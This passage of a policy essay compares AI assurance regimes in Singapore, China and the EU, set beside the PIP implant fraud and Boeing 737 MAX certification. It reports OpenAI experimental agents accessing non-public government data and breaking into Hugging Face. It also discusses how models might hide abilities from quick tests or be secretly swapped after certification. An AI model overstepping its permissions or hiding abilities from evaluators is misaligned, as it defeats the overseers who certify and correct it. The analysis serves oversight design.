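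In AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*, participants asked for standards under which two testers would reach the same result on the same system, so presumably they could not yet count on that. Some, including Miguel Fernandes of the testing firm Resaro, also wanted the foundation to accredit testing firms.

*Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (Roy Choudhury, 2026) reports that the project continued as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox and that testers had examined 30 applications by May 2026. The foundation has since launched an accreditation programme and named the first firms to qualify. It assesses firms' technical competence against IMDA's testing guidelines, along with their standing, finances and readiness to operate, and charges no fees, according to *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (The Straits Times, 2026). Alex Leung,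 co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, told the newspaper that many testers may only run public benchmarks or generic attacks against a client's system. Accreditation could keep the least competent testers out of the market, but it does less to prevent leniency, because the company still hires its own tester and can choose a different one next time.

Singapore's tests have also moved closer to the failures that worry frontier developers. In October 2026, IMDA published a kit for testing agents. It checks which tools an agent used, what information it accessed, whether it stayed within its permissions, and whether the safeguards worked. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the kit and the accreditation scheme among three new safety initiatives. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* reports that IMDA's chief executive, Ng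 Cher Pong, gave examples of agents that had overstepped when he announced the kit, including an experimental OpenAI agent that obtained non-public information from an Australian government system. As with AI Verify, companies choose whether to use the kit.

### China's test before launch

China has regulated AI through a series of narrower rules. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists separate rules for generative AI services, labels on generated content, humanlike chatbots and agents. The first, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect in August 2023. They require a provider to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if its service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. This wording is broad enough to cover most public chatbots.

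In February 2024, the Chinese government's cybersecurity standards committee set numerical thresholds for the "security assessment" in its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. The company had to prepare three banks of questions. The first had at least 2,000 questions across 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 had to be acceptable. The second had at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it had to refuse at least 95% of those sampled. A model could pass both tests by refusing nearly everything, so the third bank had at least 500 questions that it should answer, including some about Chinese politics and history, and it could refuse no more than 5% of those. A national standard on the same subject followed in 2025.

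An outsider could check these thresholds, unlike most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded. The company still has some discretion, because it writes the questions, subject to a minimum number for each risk, and may judge the answers itself. The 90% threshold also applies only to the overall score. If 50 of the 1,000 sampled questions concerned one risk, the model could fail all 50 and still pass with 95% if it passed all the others.

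The 31 risks mostly concern a model's output. They include discrimination, content that threatens state power or promotes terrorism, breaches of trade secrets and privacy, and inaccurate answers in services where errors matter most, such as medical advice. Under the 2024 requirements, providers also had to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons. The requirements set no question bank or pass rate for those dangers, so a company could meet every numerical threshold without measuring any of them.

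The company submits its assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials examine the documents and can test the model with their own questions, much as the British and American government institutes do for other risks. The filing then goes to the national office for a decision. The Cyberspace Administration publishes the names of the services that complete the process. There were 302 at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later, and the total has kept growing.

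### What follows from a bad result

| Question | AI Verify in Singapore | Filing in China |
|---|---|---|
| Who designs the assessment? | IMDA and its foundation, with advice from companies | A government standards committee |
| Who tests first? | The company, or an assessor it chooses | The company, or an assessor it chooses |
| What do officials see? | Whatever the company shares | The company's assessment and the service itself |
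| What does the public see? | Whatever the company shares | The service's name on a list |
| What follows from a bad result? | Advice | The company has to fix the problem before it can complete the filing |

Singapore does not penalize a company for ignoring an unfavorable AI Verify result. In China, a covered service needs the filing, and regulators can order its provider to correct or suspend it. The EU's internal-control procedure lies between the two, since companies assess their own products against requirements set by law.

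The Chinese penalty gives companies equally strong reasons to do the assessment and to pass it. Because the list of risks and the pass rates are public, a provider can train its model for the test. This may be what the government wants for forbidden political content, but it makes the pass rate a poor guide to how the model handles questions outside the list. Companies have less reason to cheat on AI Verify, but also less reason to take part in it.

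China also requires a filing only for public launches, because the Interim Measures do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. A similar rule would therefore not have required anyone to assess OpenAI's experimental agents before they broke into Hugging Face.

### Whether the company's answers are true

To measure how accurate these self-assessments are, someone would have to retest the same systems, or inspect the evidence behind the boxes marked "Yes", and publish how often the answers differed. Singapore's pilot had the outside testers for such a study, but its rules limited them to technical testing and excluded process compliance, which makes up most of AI Verify. The pilot's case studies can show how to test an application well, but not how many companies fill in the checklist honestly.

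The Cyberspace Administration can compare a company's report with its own test of the same service, which may give officials good reason to trust or distrust the provider. An outsider who sees only a name on the list cannot tell whether the company's figures matched the regulator's, or how many attempts the company needed.

The World Internet Conference used public information to compare how 24 countries govern frontier AI, and found most of them weaker in verification and compliance than in laws and institutions. The writing group came largely from Chinese research bodies, and contributors included employees of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. The comparison measures whether a country has arrangements for checking companies' claims, but not how often those claims are true.

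## The European Union: internal control, notified bodies and the code of practice

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for checking high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. High-risk systems are products for particular sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants or recognising faces. Before such a system reaches the market, it must go through a conformity assessment, the procedure in EU product law that shows a product meets the legal requirements. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, need no conformity assessment. Their developers assess the risks themselves, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how. The European Commission can investigate and fine developers.

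The result looks lopsided because a company that sells face recognition software may need a certificate from an outside body, while a developer whose model might help someone make a biological weapon does not need one. One reason is that product law works best for things with a defined purpose, which general-purpose models lack.

### Who assesses a high-risk system

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Sometimes the provider may do the conformity assessment itself, which the Act calls internal control. Otherwise it needs a notified body, a private or public organisation that a member state has authorised to do such assessments. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out which kind of assessment each system needs. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the rules for AI inside regulated products.

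| Type of system | Who assesses it | What following a harmonised standard changes |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics: remote identification, sorting people by biometric traits, emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them; otherwise a notified body | It lets the provider choose internal control |
| Other listed uses, including employment, education, credit and critical infrastructure | The provider | It makes the provider's conclusion harder to challenge |
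| AI that is part of a product with its own EU safety rules, such as a medical device | Whoever assesses the product under those rules | It preserves an internal route where the product's rules already offer one |

Most of the uses on the Act's list therefore need no outside assessment before sale. Legislators explained in the original Act that they were limiting outside assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers knew product safety but had little experience with AI. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, but it must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the work.

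A provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk, even though its use is on the list, if the system poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must document that judgement and register the system in an EU database, and the authorities can ask to see the reasoning. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form.

### A hiring tool and a face recognition system

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. *Annex VI*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out an internal control procedure in which the company makes three checks. First, it verifies that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products, meets the Act's requirements. Second, it examines its technical documentation to see whether the software meets the rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human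 oversight and accuracy. Third, it verifies that the way it built the software and its plan for monitoring it after sale match the documentation.

The company then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark, and registers the software. Its tests might show that the software recommends 30% of male applicants for interview and 24% of equally qualified women. The Act requires the company to look for such bias and reduce it, but sets no maximum gap, so the company decides whether six percentage points is acceptable. A national authority might not review that decision until the software has been ranking applicants for a year.

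Now suppose another company makes software that picks out banned fans in a stadium's camera footage, and that data protection law allows this use. If no harmonised standard covers the software, the company has to go to a notified body. It may choose any body authorised for this kind of system. (If the customer were the police or an immigration service, a public authority would do the assessment.)

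Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body then assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the data the company used to train and test the software. It can demand more evidence or tests, and if the company's own tests do not satisfy it, it must run suitable tests itself. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only if every other reasonable way of checking has failed, and it must give reasons for the request.

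The notified body issues a certificate if the software passes. Otherwise it refuses and explains why in detail, and if the training data are at fault, the company has to retrain the software before applying again. The notified body also reviews later changes that could affect compliance, audits the company periodically, and may enter the premises where the company develops and tests its systems.

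This is much more than AI Verify requires, and a bad finding keeps the product off the market. The company still chooses and pays its assessor, but the Act limits shopping around for a lenient verdict. The company must declare in writing that it has not made the same application elsewhere, and notified bodies must tell each other about refusals. But the company can apply first to the body with a reputation for being the most lenient.

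The European Union's 2026 amendments stop a small group of companies from choosing their own notified body. If a provider builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs an outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission. The Commission assigns the assessment to a notified body, which acts on its behalf and can lose the assignment immediately if it performs badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly.

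### Standards that are late

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the Commission requested from the European standards organisations and then listed in the EU's *Official Journal*. Following one creates a presumption of conformity, so authorities must treat the system as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows that it does not. If a standard specified how to measure the gap between male and female applicants, and the hiring company followed it, an authority that objected to the result would have to show that the software still broke the law.

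Two of those organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the AI standards in a joint committee. Their members, the national standards bodies, send experts to it, many of whom work for companies that will have to follow the standards. The Commission can refuse to list a weak standard, or list it with a restriction, in which case a biometrics provider needs a notified body for the restricted part. If the Commission lists the standard in full, the provider can assess its own compliance with detailed rules that industry experts may have mostly written, and no outsider examines the product before it goes on sale.

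The standards have arrived too late to do this. The Commission asked for them in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the draft on quality management reached public consultation only in October 2025. Notified bodies also need a common method. VDE, a German technical association, describes a draft standard, prEN 18285, that would set out the stages of an assessment and the evidence for each requirement.

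In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules, citing late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The rules for the listed uses, which had been due in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Until then, nobody can say how well either route works for AI.

The postponement also lets more systems qualify for an exemption. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without a conformity assessment, unless it significantly changes the design. Software changes often, so many companies will probably lose the exemption within a few years. But a company with a doubtful hiring tool has a good reason to launch it by November 2027 and avoid significant design changes afterward. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in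 August 2030.

### What TÜV Rheinland did not look at

Notified bodies have a longer record with medical devices, including one notorious failure. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants, and in 1997 it engaged TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, as its notified body. The approved design used a medical-grade gel, but for years PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010. By then, roughly 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants.

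PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told investigators that he had ordered his staff to hide the unapproved gel from TÜV Rheinland. Between November 1998 and March 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. PIP bought the approved gel from an outside supplier, so anyone who compared the amount it bought with the number of implants it sold would have had reason to ask whether some contained a different gel.

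Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at business records, but had to take all necessary steps if it had evidence that a device might not comply. This left a gap, because the evidence that should have alarmed TÜV Rheinland was in business records it had no general duty to read.

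The court left national law to determine when a notified body must compensate patients, and national courts reached different conclusions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017, although in 2020 it accepted in another PIP case that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients. In France, the Paris court of appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. A French court had already sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud.

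The EU's medical device regulation, adopted in 2017, addresses almost every problem the case exposed. A notified body must audit a manufacturer at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, during which it must test a sample of devices. For the riskiest devices, which include breast implants, it must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials the company made or bought match the number of finished products. National authorities and experts from other countries jointly examine the notified bodies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI.

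Notified bodies could not reassess all medical devices under the stricter checks in time. To avoid shortages, the EU in 2023 gave manufacturers until 2027 or 2028, depending on the device. The AI Act could run into the same problem. Its amendments let bodies already authorised for regulated products assess the AI in those products, under certain conditions, before they obtain authorisation under the AI Act. They must apply for that authorisation by 28 January 2028. This helps with capacity, but an inspector who is good at examining lifts or toys may know little about machine learning.

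The AI Act's own procedure adopts only part of the lesson from PIP. A notified body must audit the provider periodically, but Annex VII sets no minimum frequency and does not require unannounced visits. The body may test a certified system again during an audit, but does not have to. (A medical device that contains AI remains subject to the stricter device rules.)

An AI provider could do what PIP did with its gel by getting a certificate for one model and quietly selling a cheaper one. A notified body could catch this by secretly using the product as an ordinary customer and comparing the answers with those of the certified version. It could also compare a digital fingerprint of the model in use with that of the model it approved. Neither check would take long. A body that relies on documents and scheduled visits may be quite good at finding honest mistakes but miss nearly all deliberate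 deception, so the value of its certificate depends on which is more common. PIP shows how badly such checks can fail, but one fraud is little evidence of how often notified bodies fail.

### The code for general-purpose models

The Act's other track, for general-purpose models, involves no notified body. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), every provider of such a model must prepare technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from part of the documentation.

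Providers of models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, have further duties, even if the model is open source. They must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and tampering. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks among the risks.

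These duties are broad, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the details. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and about a thousand participants commented, including AI companies, academics and campaign groups. The Commission published the Code in July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went further than the Act.

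Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, assesses each model against it, and sends a report on the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Office can ask questions and take action, but a developer does not need its approval to release a model. The scheme is closer to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation than SB 53 is, because officials routinely receive the developer's reasoning, including parts the public never sees.

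The chapter also requires a developer to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. This requirement has two exceptions.

The developer can skip outside testing if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one for the risk in question. The earlier model must have gone through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The new one must score no higher on quick tests of the relevant abilities, and the developer must know of no other difference that would make it more dangerous. This is sensible for small updates, since few people would want a month of biological testing for every bug fix. However, the developer itself runs the quick tests and looks for the differences. If a new version had learned to hide an ability, the quick tests might not reveal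 it, and the developer would not call in the outside testers, who are most likely to find it.

The other exception applies when the developer looks for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The developer must start searching early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 working days, and must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so some such exception is hard to avoid. But the developer sets the terms of the job. If it offers two weeks of access, a low fee and a strict confidentiality agreement, good evaluators may well decline, and the developer can then report that it found nobody. The Code gives the AI Office a basis for asking about the search, but the Office would have to judge whether the search was genuine.

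Developers that reject the Code must still comply with the Act, but this rule does not bind them, because the Act requires testing without requiring an outside tester. Signatories can rely on the Code to show how they meet their duties, but they do not get the presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to make the Code binding on everyone, so outside testing before release remains voluntary for now.

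### What the Commission can do, and has done

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents and other information from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. For this evaluation, it can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or by other means. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Commission and can warn it about a dangerous model.

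After an evaluation, the Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or take it off the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. In *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam said he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

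The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office further powers over AI systems that developers build on their own models, such as chatbots. Officials can enter offices in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. A company that obstructs them risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. These powers concern the Act's rules for systems, and its separate provisions on models contain no similar right of entry. To find out how a developer tested a model for biological risks, the Commission relies mainly on documents, answers to its questions and its own tests. Even if it could enter EU offices for this purpose, many of the relevant people and records are in California.

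The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. Arab48 describes these companies' replies as being about safety, but Mondaq's more detailed account links them to training data and copyright. It is therefore unclear how many developers the Office has questioned about safety, though Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

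A request for information does not establish a violation, and the developer writes the answers, although a false or incomplete answer can lead to a fine. If a developer withholds as much as Bonta says OpenAI did in California, the Commission can then test the model itself, provided it has staff who can do so. The 2026 amendments require that the AI Office have adequate resources but do not set a budget or staffing level.

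On 11 September 2026, after the news about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies.

A recall might not have stopped OpenAI's experimental models from attacking Hugging Face. Virkkunen has said that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle, but its duties apply to models placed on the EU market. It is less clear what those duties require for a research model that no customer will use. The Commission would not say which of the companies' model versions were available in the EU.

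The AI Office may learn more from people inside the companies. It has opened a channel through which employees and contractors can report violations anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Companies that build products on another developer's model can also complain about that developer. The public has a separate complaints tool, but it does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers.

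The replies about external evaluations could be the most useful information the Commission has collected so far, because they could show how often developers used outside testers and how often they relied on an exception. The Commission has not published the replies or named the companies it asked.

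## The Boeing 737 MAX: company employees certifying for the regulator

An American aircraft maker needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can sell a new design, but the maker's own employees do most of the checking. Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) scheme, the FAA lets a company appoint staff who decide, on the agency's behalf, whether its aircraft meet the safety rules. The company pays these staff, whereas a European notified body is at least a separate organisation from the company it assesses.

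The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX under this scheme in March 2017. By March 2019, two of the aircraft had crashed and killed everyone on board.

### Why the FAA delegates

The FAA has delegated some of its work for more than 50 years, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It used to appoint individual engineers, many of them company employees, each with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which let experienced manufacturers choose and manage these people themselves. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, known as authorised representatives, during the MAX's certification.

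The FAA delegates mainly because a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft better than any official does, and because the agency could not hire enough people to examine every part of an increasingly complex machine. Speed was another reason. In 2012, Congress told the FAA to work with industry on problems in its certification process, and the agency responded in part by expanding ODA. The FAA was supposed to delegate routine, well-understood items and keep the new or safety-critical ones. By 2018, four manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

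Defenders of the system could cite the safety record of US airlines, which operated more than 10 million flights a year from 2010 to 2018 and had one passenger death in that period. A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020, after both crashes, that the certification system was effective and that delegation should continue.

The safety record of US airlines shows that a country can delegate much of its certification work to company employees and still have very safe airlines. It is weaker evidence that delegation works, because airline safety also depends on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control. The record also leaves out both MAX crashes, because neither involved a US airline.

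### Software that relied on one sensor

Boeing designed the MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines had to sit higher and further forward on the wings, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

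A faulty sensor could therefore make the software push the nose down in normal flight. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly, and FAA guidance allowed about four seconds for this. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorised representatives knew about it, but no rule required them to tell the FAA, and the House committee found no evidence that anyone did.

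Boeing also had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each MAX if the FAA made pilots of the previous 737 train in a simulator before switching to the new one. Southwest had 200 on firm order, so the promise could have cost Boeing $200 million or more. In 2013, Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and an authorised representative agreed.

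Boeing told the committee in 2020 that it had not hidden MCAS, and that over many years its employees had described it by name to regulators and customers as a new system. That may well be true. The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but most of the officials who needed to know what it could do were working from an old description.

### A stronger system and an outdated assessment

In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act more forcefully at low speed, because the aircraft did not handle well enough near a stall. The original version could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees each time it activated, and the new one by up to 2.5 degrees. After this change, Boeing did not re-evaluate the system or analyse what would happen if one or more parts failed.

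Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. Three FAA offices took part in the decisions about MCAS, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced what each knew.

| FAA office | Its part in the certification | What it knew about the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Handled pilot training requirements; let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual | Nothing until after the first crash |
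| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Supervised Boeing's representatives; had delegated the approval of MCAS to them | Nothing until after the first crash, because Boeing did not update its certification plans |
| Aircraft Certification Office | Its test pilots took part in flight tests | It knew, but did not tell the other offices |

The FAA increased the share of MAX certification tasks it delegated to Boeing from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes, found that the agency at first kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS but later delegated those too.

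Some of Boeing's representatives did part of their job by questioning the safety of MCAS. One asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could trigger it. In June 2016, after a test pilot had struggled against repeated MCAS activations, a representative raised concerns about the activations and about bad sensor data. Colleagues discounted the concerns, made minor adjustments and concluded that there was "No real requirement violation". Nobody told the FAA about the concerns.

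Unlike the inspection directors in Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme, Boeing's representatives had no duty to tell the regulator when the company overruled them. In its internal checks, Boeing found the weakness that later caused two crashes, but no one told the FAA.

### 346 deaths

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS shortly after the aircraft left Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told that crew to cut the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. Their captain did not record this step in the maintenance log.

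On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The plane crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area.

Two nearly new aircraft from different airlines crashed in much the same way within five months, which points to a fault in the design. Critics have also blamed the airlines' maintenance and the pilots' training, and there is some evidence of poor maintenance.

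### What the inquiries found

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. The transportation department's inspector general counted 42 staff, including 23 engineers. On either count, there were more than 60 authorised representatives for every FAA engineer. The FAA engineers also had their own certification work to do.

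Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, near the end of the MAX's certification. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the House committee. The two managers in charge of the MAX programme told the committee's staff that they knew of the results but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem. The survey does not show how many findings the pressure changed, but representatives who fear for their jobs are less likely than officials to judge independently.

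Boeing's representatives also had less contact with the FAA than their predecessors did. Managers and advisers at Boeing passed questions to the agency on their behalf, partly so that its experts would not receive too many inquiries. This saved time, but an engineer with a concern usually had to go through the company first.

Boeing left the FAA uninformed about a faulty alert as well as about MCAS. The alert was meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but Boeing found in August 2017 that it did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. A representative accepted the company's plan to fix it in 2020, and Boeing told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the first crash. By then it had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert. The alert was not critical to safety under FAA rules, but it was part of the approved design.

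FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts, for example over lightning protection on the Boeing 787. In an internal survey that ended in February 2020, one FAA employee said of meetings with Boeing, "It feels like we are showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons." Among respondents in the service that certifies aircraft, 54% thought the FAA delegated inappropriately. Only a quarter of the staff responded, so the survey may overrepresent unhappy employees.

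Democratic staff wrote the House report, in harsh language. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) published a drier audit in February 2021 that reached similar conclusions on the main points. The OIG found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the ODA structure did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. If so, stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have been enough.

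### The 2020 reform

Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each new person a manufacturer selects to act on the FAA's behalf, and the manufacturer may not stop these people from talking to the agency directly. The act also makes it illegal for a supervisor at a manufacturer of large aircraft to interfere with their work, for example by threatening them.

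Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. For any system that, like MCAS, can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilots, this includes how the system works and how it can fail. The FAA may not delegate the safety findings for critical design features until it has itself reviewed the assumptions about how people will behave, such as an assumption that pilots will react within four seconds.

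The act left the representatives on the company's payroll. An expert panel required by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit and made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reported that the inspector general wanted the FAA to go beyond the changes it had already made. The Department of Transportation OIG lists two of its 14 recommendations as still open, including one on the rule for adding new technology to old designs.

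### Delegation after the door-plug accident

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, but nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair and that four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing.

This was a manufacturing failure, so it provides little evidence about how Boeing's representatives approve designs. It does suggest that it is not enough for a regulator to take work back from a company. Since 2019, the FAA's own inspectors had issued every new MAX's airworthiness certificate, which clears an individual aircraft to fly, but their approval at the end of production could not make up for a missing record of work inside the factory.

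The FAA responded by limiting MAX production and increasing its inspections, but it kept the ODA scheme. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years, and that September it let the company issue some airworthiness certificates again, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. The same month, it proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a company representative to approve a MAX that the representative considered non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The alleged violations took place in 2023 and 2024, about three years after Congress outlawed interference by supervisors.

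### Redoing the decisive analysis

In their proposal for AI audits, Brundage and colleagues cite the MAX as a warning about excessive self-certification. But FAA officials could have signed every form themselves and still missed the danger if they had accepted Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond. They needed to be able to redo the analysis on which the safety of MCAS depended. That meant putting pilots who had not been told about MCAS in a simulator, feeding the software a false sensor reading, and timing the pilots' response. The test would have been fairly cheap, but someone at the FAA had to know how much depended on the result.

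If a government let AI developers' employees certify safeguards on its behalf, it would need the same ability. Suppose a developer's case for releasing a model depends on an estimate that an expert would need 500 hours to break its filters. Officials would have to recognize that the case depends on this estimate, then test it on the current model and again after any important change. Giving an assessed model new tools or letting it work unsupervised for longer is a bit like giving MCAS more control over the tail, because the old assessment may no longer apply. Embedded evaluators could help spot such changes, provided they can report them to someone with the power to act.

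An important weakness in the comparison is that AI lacks aviation's settled standards and decades of accident data. An FAA engineer who repeated the simulator test would have known that 10 seconds was too long, but an official who found that an expert could break a model's filters in 200 hours, instead of 500, would have no agreed standard for deciding whether that was still safe enough. Aircraft designs also stay in service for decades, while developers replace their models within months, which leaves much less time to repeat an analysis or learn from accidents.

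## California and Illinois: private auditors under state rules

A government with too few experts of its own can license outside firms to check developers' safety measures and let developers choose among them. California adopted a version of this idea in September 2026, but developers don't have to take part. Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028.

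### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in 2023. Under this scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must pay one of these regulators for oversight (Weil 2026, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*), and the regulators compete for their business. A regulator that fails to deliver the outcomes can lose its licence.

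If the government required a model's bioweapon filters to withstand 500 hours of expert attack, one private regulator might hire people to attack them, and another might build software that does it faster. Officials would not have to choose between the methods, only test a sample of approved models to see whether the filters held. Checking results is harder when the goal is to prevent a rare disaster, because even a careless regulator could go many years without a disaster. The government would then need a measurable substitute, such as the 500 hours, and someone would have to know enough to choose it.

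Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, turned the idea into model legislation. It calls the private assessors independent verification organizations (IVOs). Fathom argues that AI develops faster than agencies can oversee it, that it is too complex for most regulators, and that companies have too little incentive to serve the public interest.

Fathom's version is gentler on developers, because they opt in and certification partly protects them from lawsuits. Scholl points out in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that Hadfield and Clark would let a private regulator impose penalties on a developer, while an IVO's only serious sanction is to stop certifying a client, which also ends the client's payments to the IVO.

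### SB 813 as signed

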